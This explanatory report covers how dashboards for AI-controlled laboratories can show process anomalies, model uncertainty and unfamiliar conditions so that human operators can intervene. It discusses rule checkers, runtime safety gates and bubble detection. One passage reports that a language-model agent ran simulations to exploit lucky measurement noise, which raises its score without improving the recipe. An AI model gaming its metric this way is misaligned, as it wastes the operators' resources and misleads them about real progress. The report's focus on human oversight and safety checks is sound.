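# Operator dashboards for AI-controlled laboratories: showing uncertainty and unfamiliar conditions so that people can intervene

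## What an AI-controlled laboratory does and what its operator is for

In an AI-controlled laboratory, software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and machines carry it out. Much of the literature calls this a self-driving laboratory. It still has an operator, who supervises it while it runs and can change or stop it. The operator may be in another room or asleep at home. They see the laboratory mostly through a dashboard, which is the set of screens, messages and controls that connect them to the machines and the software directing them.

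King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the arrangement to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery that used the results of one set of experiments to choose the next. King treats this feedback as the defining feature. By that standard, a pipetting robot working through a fixed list of samples does not qualify, even if it runs with few people present.

An AI-controlled laboratory usually has automated instruments, an AI component that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the equipment and manages the data (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*). Some laboratories fit all of this into one compact device. In others, a robot carries samples between stations. The A-Lab, for example, links a powder dispenser, a tube furnace and an X-ray diffractometer in this way. *UniLabOS*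 (2025), which describes an operating system for such laboratories, reports that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous operation.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, finds that AI-controlled laboratories have become much easier to connect and coordinate. But it finds no verified case of a system making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment from end to end, and it argues that checking candidate discoveries has become harder than producing them. People still do much of that checking.

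### Once round the loop

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a very simple but complete loop that experiments with food colouring. The task is to find a mixture that absorbs light in the same way as a given sample. The software chooses volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water that add up to 250 microlitres. A robot arm makes the mixture in a small well of a plastic plate, and a plate reader measures the light it absorbs at three wavelengths. A program then computes how far the reading is from the target, and the software updates its model with the result before choosing again.

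One pass is called a run, which is one physical experiment from preparation to measured result. Here each run took about four and a half minutes. A campaign is a series of runs towards one goal. Each of the six dye campaigns had 48 runs and lasted around four hours, and nobody intervened in any of them.

Nobody can try every mixture, so the choice usually relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts a run's result and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Three of the dye campaigns used Gaussian processes, a kind of model whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the mixtures it has data for. An acquisition function then uses the predictions and uncertainties to choose the next run. A common one, expected improvement, ranks each candidate by how much, on average, it should beat the best result so far.

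Suppose the best yield of a reaction so far is 71%. One candidate has a predicted yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another has a predicted yield of 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.4 points for the first candidate and 3.5 for the second, so the software picks the second, despite its lower predicted yield. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between exploiting what looks good and exploring what is uncertain. A strange-looking run with a wide uncertainty may therefore be what the method ought to produce, so the operator can't treat either sign alone as an alarm.

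Errors spread at the updating step. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for liquid-handling robots, points out that a run can fail without raising any error and simply return a number. That number enters the model, and the mistake affects later choices. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about a single false observation. Slower problems come from the laboratory itself. Chen and colleagues list instrument drift, variation between reagent lots, and changes in ambient conditions, all of which can make old results a poor guide to new ones.

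### Two kinds of controller

The controller is usually a statistical optimiser of the kind just described. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which Lee and colleagues call the most widely adopted method. More recently, some builders have instead used a language-model agent, a large language model that reads the results so far, writes and runs analysis code, and proposes the next run. Qin and colleagues tried both on the same robot, with the same three target colours.

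The optimiser began each campaign with 12 random mixtures and then chose 36 more. It matched two of the three targets, after 21 and 34 runs, but never matched the third. In that campaign, the later wells came out almost uniformly red, and the error levelled off about five times higher than in the first campaign. Qin and colleagues interpret this as the optimiser settling into a narrow region of the search space, and they report no fault in the equipment. An ordinary optimiser keeps the model structure and settings that its builders gave it, and it keeps proposing runs even if these suit the problem badly. Lee and colleagues note that a purely data-driven optimiser may also suggest alloy compositions that nobody could make.

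The agent, built on the model Claude Opus 5, matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 runs. It fitted straight lines, saturation curves and other models as the data came in. One campaign per target and method is too few to rank the two controllers. Once the agent concluded that only measurement noise remained, it used the runs it had left to repeat nearly identical mixtures. For the third target, it also ran simulations to work out how to take advantage of lucky noise, which can improve the score without improving the recipe. Its best result on that target came at run 15, and the other 33 runs, which took more than two and a half hours of robot time, brought nothing better.

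A mistake with food colouring does little harm. An agent that writes its own laboratory commands can do more, because a command may be valid code and still overheat a reaction or drive a robot arm into an instrument. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for safety limits in these laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Chen and colleagues also warn of proposals that are hard to reproduce and that break feasibility or safety limits in subtle ways. They recommend that separate tools check each proposal before the machines act on it.

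The two controllers also leave different evidence. An operator can plot the optimiser's surrogate model at any time. The agent in the dye laboratory changed models mid-campaign and explained its choices in writing, and somebody has to read and judge those explanations. Lee and colleagues describe a hybrid, BORA, in which a language model steps in when the optimiser gets stuck.

### The operator's position

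*Safe-SDL* observes that laboratory safety practice assumes someone is present to recognise the signs of a runaway reaction and respond. In an AI-controlled laboratory, the operator may make most decisions before the first run. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that submits samples to an instrument. A person approves the objective, method, candidate samples and budget once, and the agent then works within those limits.

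After that, the operator may have nothing to do for hours, until something unusual happens and the system calls them. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports on a language-model agent that runs a chemistry platform named RoboChem-Flex. Most faults there are transient, such as a dropped device connection, and clear when the software reconnects to the equipment. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system enters a state that requires a human. The operator therefore gets few easy cases to practise on.

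Some laboratories without AI control are staffed similarly. *A flexible test facility for liquid xenon detector development* (2025) describes equipment that as few as two people can run. A monitoring program emails and repeatedly phones the designated operator when a reading leaves its permitted range, and a server elsewhere raises the alarm if it loses contact with the laboratory's monitoring computer. The second safeguard is worth copying because, under the operating system that *UniLabOS* describes, the local computer keeps executing queued tasks when the outside network fails. An operator at home could be looking at a frozen screen while the machines keep running.

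Some requests for help require the operator to fix something physically. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) argue that current designs often assume near-perfect automation. They had people use a remotely controlled robot arm to fix three staged faults: a vial transfer that had stopped halfway, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial.

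Researchers disagree about how long a laboratory should run without a person. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities that many research groups share, where a failure is expensive, and favors supervised operation. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in production use, in which most ran only a handful of steps before a human intervened, far fewer than an unattended night in a laboratory would involve.

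An operator woken by a call at three in the morning lacks situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose the pressure in a reactor line has risen from 3 to 5 bar in two hours. Perception is seeing the rise. Comprehension is recognizing that solid is probably building up in the tube, because the pumps are delivering at a constant rate. Projection is working out that the line will reach its 6-bar limit in another hour if the pressure keeps rising at this rate. The wrist camera that Wu and colleagues fitted to their robot arm mainly supports perception, as does a wall of live readings. The tired operator has to work out the rest from trends, context and knowledge of the equipment, and a dashboard can make that easier.

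### An example laboratory

The running example in this report is an invented laboratory. Two pumps push two reagent solutions through a heated tube, called the flow reactor, where the solutions react. A valve sends a small sample of the output to a liquid chromatograph, which separates the mixture into its components and measures how much of each is present. A statistical optimiser sets the temperature, flow rate and ratio of the two reagents to maximise the yield of product.

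Each run takes 40 minutes, which makes 36 a day. The operator also looks after two other machines and is in the building from 08:00 to 18:00. For the remaining 14 hours, or 21 runs, the room is empty and the operator is on call with a phone and a laptop.

Laboratories of roughly this kind exist. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboChem-Flex, the platform that the agent in *La Agente Óptima* controlled. One of the tasks listed in Robohub's *RoboChem Flex* is to optimise a light-driven reaction, using liquid chromatography for the measurements.

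### Four questions for the dashboard

At 08:00 the operator of the flow reactor has 21 new runs to judge. The operator needs to know whether the runs worked physically, how uncertain the model is, whether the campaign is progressing, and whether conditions are still like those the model learned from. The dashboard should show these four answers separately rather than combine them into one green light, because any of them can be good while another is bad.

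A robot can complete its physical work without the campaign making progress. In the optimiser's third dye campaign, the robot dispensed and measured all 48 mixtures without manual help, but the campaign missed its target.

A model's uncertainty can be narrow even when conditions are unfamiliar. Suppose somebody refills the flow reactor from a new, weaker lot of reagent. The model does not take the lot number as an input, so its prediction intervals can stay as narrow as before, even though its predictions are now too high.

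A campaign's progress chart can also show an improvement that didn't happen. The chart usually plots the best result so far, so the line never gets worse. If residue from an earlier sample stays in the chromatograph and raises one reading from 74% to 81%, the line jumps because of a bad measurement, and the night looks like the best of the week.

A run can also fail under familiar conditions. The optimiser may set a temperature, flow rate and ratio close to those of a dozen earlier runs, with the same reagents and room temperature, and an air bubble in one pump can still spoil the result.

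The four answers are related in practice, since a blocked tube may well affect several at once. But their remedies differ, so an operator who knows only that something is wrong cannot choose among them. A bubble calls for purging the pump and repeating the run, a weak reagent lot for collecting new data or opening a fresh bottle, and a stuck campaign perhaps for widening the search space.

### Timely and correct interventions

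An intervention is any operator action that changes, pauses, repairs or stops the laboratory's work. It is timely if it takes effect before the harm does:

time to detect + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to harm

Detection begins when the problem starts and ends when a sensor or program registers it. Noticing ends when the operator becomes aware of the problem, diagnosis ends when the operator has settled on a cause, and action ends when the control has taken effect.

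Suppose a fitting on the flow reactor begins to leak solvent at 02:00. A sensor in the drip tray trips after 3 minutes, and a phone alert wakes the operator 6 minutes later. The operator takes 10 minutes to find the cause and 1 minute to stop the pumps, so the pumps stop 20 minutes after the leak began. That is soon enough if the tray takes 30 minutes to overflow, but not if it takes 15. If it takes only 10, the pumps need an automatic cut-off, because finding the cause and stopping the pumps would take 11 minutes even if the leak were detected instantly and the operator were already at the screen.

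The time to harm depends on the kind of harm. A false yield endangers no one, but it skews the optimiser's choices from the next one onward, and another badly chosen run can be added every 40 minutes. The time to act is also easy to underestimate. In the system that *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes, the Stop control cancels what the agent is doing but does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already begun.

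An operator intervenes correctly by taking the right action on a real problem and doing nothing otherwise. The operator can go wrong by choosing the wrong remedy, leaving a real fault alone, or interfering with a healthy campaign. The last mistake is a constant temptation when the acquisition function is designed to pick runs that look odd. For example, an operator who deletes a surprising 90% yield as an obvious error may be deleting the campaign's best result.

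The longer an operator spends diagnosing a problem, the more likely they are to choose the right action, but the less time they have to act before harm occurs. A safe hold, a state in which equipment and samples can wait without harm until a person decides what to do, gives the operator more time. In the flow reactor, that might mean flushing the tube with clean solvent and switching off the heater, which would sacrifice one run.

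## Live data from the instruments: did the experiment run as intended?

A yield of 81% can be interpreted only if the pumps delivered the right volumes, the tube reached the right temperature and the chromatograph measured the right sample. The operator checks these conditions using process data, the readings that sensors and devices produce during a run. The operator looks for process anomalies, which are departures from normal physical operation such as leaks, blockages or failed transfers.

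### Which readings matter

In equipment that pumps liquid, pressure is often the most informative reading. In the flow reactor, a sudden fall can indicate a leak, and a slow rise can indicate a clogging tube. Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, link similar patterns to likely causes in high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). Pressure that drifts towards zero suggests that a pump is drawing on an empty bottle, and fluctuating pressure suggests that liquid is escaping through a loose connection. The researchers had not yet confirmed these causes by producing the faults on purpose.

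Temperature and flow rate matter because the optimiser records each yield under the settings it requested, whether or not the machines delivered them. If the requested temperature is 90 °C and the heater reaches only 84 °C, a correct yield is recorded under the wrong temperature. Flow rate also determines when a sample is ready. A 10-millilitre tube takes 10 minutes to fill with new mixture at 1 millilitre a minute, and 20 minutes at half that rate. A valve that always takes its sample after 15 minutes will, at the lower rate, send the previous run's mixture to the chromatograph. The result will then be assigned to the wrong run, even though the equipment is working and the measurement is accurate. The dashboard therefore has to track sample identity, meaning which material each result came from.

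Cameras can show foam, an empty holder or a crooked plate. A camera at the automation company Tetsuwan Scientific detected bubbles in a tube of reagent, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (2026), a blog essay on AI agents that operate instruments. According to the same essay, Tetsuwan measured 9,143 pipetted volumes and found that about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates. This can happen even when every device works properly, so each sample's record should also include its position on the plate.

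A device may acknowledge a command long before carrying it out. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three replies. "Accepted" means that the command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means that the device has met the condition for finishing, and "failed" means that the device or its connection cannot finish the job. A dashboard that shows a green tick for "accepted" can make a stuck valve look like a finished step. Zhang and colleagues also want every reading to include its unit, sampling time, quality flag and calibration version. The sampling time would let operators notice a frozen screen, for example when a steady 80 °C reading is nine minutes old.

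The queue of planned runs and the stock of consumables are most useful when combined. Suppose each run of the flow reactor uses 10 millilitres of one reagent, and the bottle holds 160 millilitres when the operator leaves at 18:00. That is enough for only 16 of the 21 overnight runs, which the operator could easily miss from the volume alone, so it is better to display "Runs out at 04:40" than "160 ml".

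### How one false result misleads the optimiser

Gusev and colleagues warn that Bayesian optimisation needs several further observations to recover from a false signal, and at worst may not recover. The residue in the chromatograph, for example, could raise the reading for the reactor's best yield so far from 74% to 81%. If the model predicts a yield of 72% for a candidate elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the false reading cuts that candidate's expected improvement over the best result from about 1.5 points to 0.2. The optimiser is then less likely to explore that promising region and more likely to test settings similar to those that gave the false result.

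Repeating those settings corrects the error slowly. If the model averages the readings, its estimate falls to 77.5% after one accurate repeat and is still almost 76% after three, which take two hours.

A falsely low result can do more lasting damage. If a bubble turns an 85% yield into 40%, the model predicts poor results around those settings, the optimiser avoids them, and nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake. It is therefore better to check results before they enter the model, and better still to prevent the faults that would spoil them.

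### Fixed rules before a command

In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) describe software that checks each command before a device receives it. They built it for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. For example, a dosing device's door must be open before a robot arm reaches inside.

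RABIT intercepts a command and compares its preconditions with the current state of the laboratory. For an arm movement, it can also simulate the path to look for collisions. If the command passes, the device carries it out, and RABIT then reads the actual state of all the devices. If this differs from the expected state, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user.

Eleven of its rules should apply to most laboratories, such as one that a heater's setting must not exceed its threshold. Four are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that a container must have a stopper on before it goes into the centrifuge. Similar rules for the flow reactor might forbid heating while the pumps are off, or sampling before enough new mixture has passed through the tube.

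To test RABIT, a collaborator played a careless programmer and made 16 potentially dangerous changes to working scripts. The scripts ran on a testbed with inexpensive robot arms and mock equipment. RABIT caught 8 of the 16 at first, 12 after its developers modified it, and 13 with the simulator. It raised no false alarms. The later figures are not an independent test, since the developers had already seen the misses. Wattoo and colleagues caution against reading any of these figures as a detection rate for real laboratories.

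RABIT missed a script in which the arm never picked up its vial and the experiment carried on without it, because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera watched the bench. It also missed a case in which one make of arm silently skipped a movement it could not perform, where the other make would have halted with an error. RABIT caught all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three whose worst effect was wasted chemicals. An optimiser is more likely to learn from the results of mistakes that only waste chemicals, because the equipment still works and the campaign continues.

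A later test at Carnegie Mellon University used cameras to monitor the equipment and the Model Hardware Standard to connect AI agents to the instruments. The standard is a specification from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a company blog's summary of the project, the researchers staged six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. Six staged faults are too few to establish a detection rate.

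Rules also need upkeep. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering descriptions of the equipment into RABIT, and RABIT's developers spent another four correcting them, including a minus sign that should have been a plus. Checking a command took only about 0.03 seconds, or 2 seconds with the simulator. The response to a violation also needs thought, because RABIT stops everything at once, which could leave an arm holding a volatile substance where somebody might bump into it.

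### Limits that apply throughout a run

A command can be safe when the software sends it and dangerous ten minutes later. The runtime gate that Zhang and colleagues propose therefore keeps checking during the run, including long waits for a reaction to finish or a sample to cool. They write its central rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that measurements must satisfy over a period of time. In words, the rule is:

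*At every moment of the period, the temperature must be at or below its critical limit, the contact force must be at or below its maximum, and the robot must keep at least the minimum distance from protected labware.*

The gate also calculates how close the laboratory is to breaking the rule. It divides the distance from each limit by a fixed scale, so that degrees, newtons and millimetres become comparable, and takes the smallest result:

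margin = min[(T<sub>crit</sub> − T)/s<sub>T</sub>, (F<sub>max</sub> − F)/s<sub>F</sub>, (d − d<sub>safe</sub>)/s<sub>d</sub>]

Here T is the temperature, F the contact force, d the distance from the labware, and each s the scale for that measurement. Suppose the temperature is 112 °C with a limit of 120 °C and a scale of 20 °C, which gives 0.4. The force is 4 newtons with a limit of 10 and a scale of 10, which gives 0.6. The robot is 25 millimetres from a vial, with a minimum of 20 and a scale of 50, which gives 0.1. The margin is the smallest of these values, 0.1. If the gate requires at least 0.15, it blocks pending commands and starts a preset safe response, even though every measurement is still within its limit. An operator who sees only "margin 0.1" can't tell what is wrong, so the dashboard should also show which measurement is responsible, in this case the distance from the vial.

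The gate responds the same way when a safety reading is invalid or out of date, or when a device stops sending its regular signal. This is a sensible default for an unattended laboratory, although a failed sensor can end a healthy run. The gate can also miss a brief spike between two readings. The rule does not cover pressure, so the flow reactor would need an extra term for its 6-bar limit.

All this is still a design. Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control software but have not yet tested the gate on real hardware. They plan to stage faults and measure how many hazardous actions the gate intercepts, how often it blocks normal ones, and how long the laboratory takes to reach a safe state. Staging faults matters because a record without accidents would show little about the gate if nothing had gone wrong.

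*Safe-SDL*, the framework that shares its name with this gate, includes a controller that can alter a command instead of blocking it. The controller makes the smallest change that keeps the equipment within its limits. For a heater, a simple version of its condition is:

rate of heating ≤ γ × (temperature limit − current temperature)

The constant γ determines how fast the temperature may rise as it nears the limit. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by up to 1 °C a minute when it is 10 °C below the limit, but by only 0.2 °C a minute when it is 2 °C below. The guarantee that the temperature won't exceed the limit depends on an accurate thermometer and a good mathematical model of the heater.

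Such a correction also changes the experiment. If the optimiser specifies 125 °C and the controller holds the tube just below 120 °C, the surrogate model should receive the temperature the tube reached. Otherwise, the data will contain a false entry even though the safety measure worked. The dashboard should show both temperatures.

### A learned detector for bubbles

Some faults, such as air bubbles in HPLC, stay within every limit and show up only in the shape of a trace. A bubble that reaches the column, where the separation takes place, can change when a compound emerges, distort its peak or make the peak disappear. In the flow reactor, any of these could produce a false yield. Bubbles also leave a characteristic pattern in the pump pressure that an experienced chemist can recognise.

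Gusev and colleagues trained a detector to recognise it at Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote users. They had first tried simple formulas, such as the rate at which pressure changed, but these did not transfer well enough between methods and instruments.

The researchers started with about 25,000 HPLC runs. An expert reviewed some of them and found 93 with bubbles. Labelling every run by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers paired each bubble case with ten other randomly drawn runs, which they presumed were normal. They trained preliminary models on this sample and used them to score the whole collection. The expert then reviewed the 287 runs that the models rated as likely to have bubbles and another 213 on which their predictions conflicted. This second round brought the total to 567 bubble cases, and a third brought it to 700. The researchers stopped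 there because few uncertain traces remained.

The final detector is a small neural network that reads a pressure trace and returns a bubble score between 0 and 1. Its training set contained the 700 bubble cases and 7,000 normal traces. The expert had checked only 261 of the normal traces. The rest were selected because an earlier version of the detector had given them low scores.

After installing the detector in the laboratory, Gusev and colleagues had an expert label 967 new runs. The detector's accuracy was 0.96, meaning that it classified 96% of them correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of bubbles that it found, was 0.92. The counts in the study's supplement add up as follows:

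| | Expert found a bubble | Expert found no bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the run | 237 | 20 |
| Detector did not flag it | 19 | 691 |

About 92% of the flags were therefore correct, though that share would be lower in a laboratory where bubbles were rarer. Bubbles affected 26% of the test runs, far more than the roughly 1% the researchers first assumed.

The network did worse than its average on some combinations of instrument and chromatography type, as the supplement by Gusev and colleagues shows. For ion-exchange runs on instruments with one particular light-scattering detector, it missed 13 of 27 bubbles, and its accuracy was only 0.63. Its training set had only 15 traces from that combination, none of them with a bubble. The training set also had no bubble cases from instruments made by Waters, and the network missed the only bubble in the 37 Waters test runs. Gusev and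 colleagues call their framework instrument-agnostic, which may be true of the method, but a laboratory with different equipment should expect to collect its own examples and retest the network. Until then, the dashboard should label a low score from an untested instrument "not validated" instead of "normal".

The scores can also point to a faulty instrument. Gusev and colleagues compared eight instruments, each with at least 100 runs, and found that the scores of one had shifted noticeably upwards. Its check valves, which stop liquid from flowing backwards through the pump, were faulty. After a repair, high scores became less common. The laboratory's routine qualification tests, which use known standards to check an instrument, take place only weekly or monthly and can miss intermittent faults like this. One faulty instrument is weak evidence that the scores are more sensitive than those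 tests, but comparing scores across instruments takes little extra work once the laboratory has them.

### What to do with a bubble score

The detector works on complete traces. When a run's data reach the database, the software calculates the score and stores it in the run's metadata. By then it is too late to save the sample, but an optimiser can still exclude a doubtful yield if someone has programmed it to read the score. Gusev and colleagues leave automatic repeats of affected runs to future work.

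A high score does not prove that the result is wrong. They report that bubbles made no appreciable difference to the measurements in the qualification runs more than 90% of the time, so discarding every flagged run would waste a lot of good data. If bubbles were as common in the flow reactor as in the 967-run test, the detector would flag five or six of the 21 overnight runs, and most of those yields might be sound.

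It makes more sense to hold a flagged yield until a person or another program has checked the chromatogram. If the peaks have their usual positions and shapes, the yield can go into the model. If not, the laboratory can analyse the sample again or repeat the run. Repeating is not always possible, because some HPLC runs use up the whole sample.

### The Genentech bubble episode

In August 2026, Anthropic published early results from laboratories that had tried its Model Hardware Standard. The biotechnology company Genentech used it to let Claude run a routine protein measurement with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Anthropic reports that when samples foamed, the resulting errors could only be corrected physically, and Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to recognise them as physical failures rather than software bugs.

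Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude's first response produced more foam. According to the summary by noze, this happened because Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid further. The researchers told it to move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

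This is a single episode, and nobody has published how often such errors occur. Anthropic has a product to promote, although that makes its admission of a failure more credible. According to noze, Claude had recovered by itself from other errors in the same project, including failures to pick up pipette tips. Retrying often makes sense after a missed tip, but it makes a foam problem worse. An agent or a tired operator who sees only an error code may not know which of the two has occurred.

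The code may also point to the wrong part of the machine. Bubbles can make a pipette draw up the wrong volume, cause false readings from the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and spoil the final optical reading. One patch of foam might therefore appear as three unrelated faults in three devices.

### What an error message should contain

RABIT's published algorithm has three alert texts: "Invalid Command!", "Invalid trajectory!" and "Device malfunction!" The last appears when the expected and actual states differ. RABIT has both states in memory at that moment, so it could display a far more useful message, for example that a door should be open but its sensor reads closed.

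For a bubble in the flow reactor's chromatograph, a message might read:

> **Run 17: probable air bubble in the chromatograph.** Pump pressure swung between 150 and 210 bar from minute 4 to minute 7; the normal range is 197 to 203 bar. The bubble score is 0.94. The yield is on hold and has not entered the model. The pump needs purging before the analysis is repeated.

The message keeps the observation separate from the suspected cause, so the operator can accept the pressure reading and still question the explanation. It also shows what happened to the data and whether a simple retry is safe. If several causes are plausible, the message should list them. The Emerald detector, for instance, only estimates the likelihood of a bubble, so a low score does not rule out an empty bottle or a worn pump.

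Naming the fault that came first also helps. Zhang and colleagues label failures by source, such as a bad proposal from the model, a device fault or a block by the safety system. They base the main label on the first event that prevented normal completion. Suppose a pump fails, the reactor's readings become invalid, and the safety system blocks the next command. If the dashboard shows only the latest event, the operator will start by investigating the safety system, which worked correctly, instead of the pump.

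### What to display permanently

A reading should always be on screen if the operator may have to act on it before the current run ends, or could misinterpret the other readings without it. None of these studies tested screen layouts with operators, so the choice below of which flow reactor readings to keep on screen is a design judgement.

| | Always visible | One click away |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Current value, recent trend and 6-bar limit | Full trace for every run |
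| Temperature and flow | Measured values beside requested values | Earlier runs and calibration records |
| Device state | Current step, elapsed and expected time, age of the latest reading | Log of commands and replies |
| Results | Number on hold and the highest bubble score | Chromatograms, sample histories and reagent lots |
| Queue and consumables | When the first supply will run out | Planned runs and the level in each bottle |
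| Images | None during normal operation | Live view and stored pictures |

When an anomaly occurs, the relevant picture or trace should open with the message, so that the operator doesn't have to search for it.

A batch average can hide one bad run. At Emerald, experienced users see the average, minimum and maximum bubble score for a batch. If 20 overnight runs score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the average is only 0.06, which looks reassuring. The maximum reveals the problem, and clicking it should open that run. Each instrument's score distribution changes over weeks, so it belongs on a maintenance page that somebody reviews regularly during the day.

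## How uncertain the model is, and whether its stated uncertainty can be trusted

Suppose a run in the flow reactor went as intended, with the right volumes pumped and a low bubble score, but the yield was 58% and the surrogate model had predicted 72%. Whether this should worry the operator depends on the prediction's uncertainty. A 14-point miss is unremarkable if the standard deviation was 12 points, but if it was 3 points, either something in the laboratory has changed or the model is overconfident.

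The optimiser uses the same uncertainty estimate to choose which settings to test. If the estimate is too small, the acquisition function skips settings worth testing, and if it is too large, the campaign uses runs on settings the model already predicts well.

### Lack of data and scatter need different remedies

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more runs can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the results that remains no matter how many runs the laboratory makes. If five runs at identical settings give yields of 70, 74, 69, 73 and 71%, their standard deviation of about 2 percentage points estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

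The two parts add as variances, so a single error bar can hide which one is larger. Suppose candidate A lies in an untried region, with an epistemic standard deviation of 12 points and scatter of 2. Candidate B lies among a dozen earlier runs, with an epistemic standard deviation of 2 and scatter of 12, perhaps because solid forms in the tube at those settings. The total is about 12.2 points for both. The operator should let the optimiser try A, since one run there will greatly reduce the model's uncertainty. Another run at B will barely reduce it, so the operator should look for the physical cause of the scatter. If the cause can't be fixed, the operator can either avoid the region or average repeated runs. Four repeats halve the uncertainty about the average yield at B, but the next single result will scatter as much as before.

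The division also depends on the model's inputs. If the laboratory alternates between a strong and a weak reagent lot and the model does not take the lot as an input, the difference in results looks like scatter. Once somebody adds the lot number, the model can learn the lot's effect. Unexplained growth in scatter is therefore a reason to look for an unrecorded variable.

Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, draw lessons from a campaign of more than 25,000 runs over two years. They describe estimating measurement scatter either from control runs or by letting the software find the value that best fits the data. They caution that using a single value for the whole search space is an approximation. In the flow reactor, a single value would make the intervals too wide where the liquid flows smoothly and too narrow where solid forms.

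### How a Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty

A Gaussian process is the most common surrogate model in these laboratories. Snapp and Brown suggest thinking of its prediction as a weighted average of a prior guess and all the earlier results, with nearby runs counting for more. For a candidate run x, the predicted mean and variance are:

μ(x) = m + c<sup>T</sup>(K + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup>(y − m)

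s²(x) = k(x, x) − c<sup>T</sup>(K + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup>c

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The candidate's settings, here temperature, flow rate and reagent ratio |
| m | The prior mean, which is the model's guess before it has any data |
| y | The column of earlier results; y − m subtracts the prior mean from each |
| k(x, x′) | The kernel, which gives how strongly the model expects the yields at two settings to vary together; k(x, x) is the variance before any data |
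| c | The column of kernel values between the candidate and each earlier run |
| K | The square table of kernel values between every pair of earlier runs |
| σ² | The variance of the measurement noise |
| I | The identity matrix, which adds σ² to each run's own entry in K |
| <sup>T</sup>, <sup>−1</sup> | Turning a column into a row, and inverting a matrix |

The second formula starts with the variance at x before any data and subtracts the reduction due to the earlier runs. The result is only the epistemic part, which is the uncertainty about the average yield at those settings. To predict the next measurement, the software must add the measurement noise variance, σ². A dashboard should indicate whether it shows uncertainty about the average yield or about the next measurement. If a band labelled 90% leaves out the measurement noise, far more than 10% of the measured yields may fall outside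 it.

The results y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. So while the kernel and the noise value stay fixed, a surprising yield changes the prediction, but the interval is as wide as it would be after an expected yield. A surprising yield can affect the width only when the software re-estimates the kernel's settings or the noise.

A small example shows what happens far from the data. Take one earlier run without measurement noise and a prior standard deviation of 1. A popular kernel, the squared exponential, is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two settings and l is the length scale, roughly the distance over which yields stay similar. K is then just 1, and for a candidate at distance x from the earlier run, c is exp(−x²/2l²). The variance becomes:

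s²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/l²)

The standard deviation is 0 at the earlier run, about 0.47 half a length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away. It cannot exceed 1.

For the flow reactor, suppose the only run so far gave a 71% yield at 90 °C. The prior mean is 50%, the prior standard deviation is 15 points, and the length scale for temperature is 10 °C:

| Temperature | Distance in length scales | Predicted yield | Standard deviation |
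|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 0 | 71.0% | 0 points |
| 95 °C | 0.5 | 68.5% | 7.1 points |
| 100 °C | 1 | 62.7% | 11.9 points |
| 110 °C | 2 | 52.8% | 14.9 points |
| 120 °C | 3 | 50.2% | 15.0 points |
| 190 °C | 10 | 50.0% | 15.0 points |

Beyond about two length scales from the data, the display looks practically the same no matter how much farther away the conditions are. At 190 °C the solvent might boil or the product might decompose, but the model's output is practically the same as at 120 °C. Recognising such conditions requires a separate score that measures how different they are from the data.

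The length scale is also an estimate. If the software wrongly estimates it as 20 °C, it will report a standard deviation of 7.1 points at 100 °C instead of 11.9, and operators won't be able to detect the mistake from the band. Snapp and Brown also note that Gaussian processes can only model smooth surfaces. If the yield drops abruptly above a certain temperature, the model will show a gentle slope with a narrow band around it.

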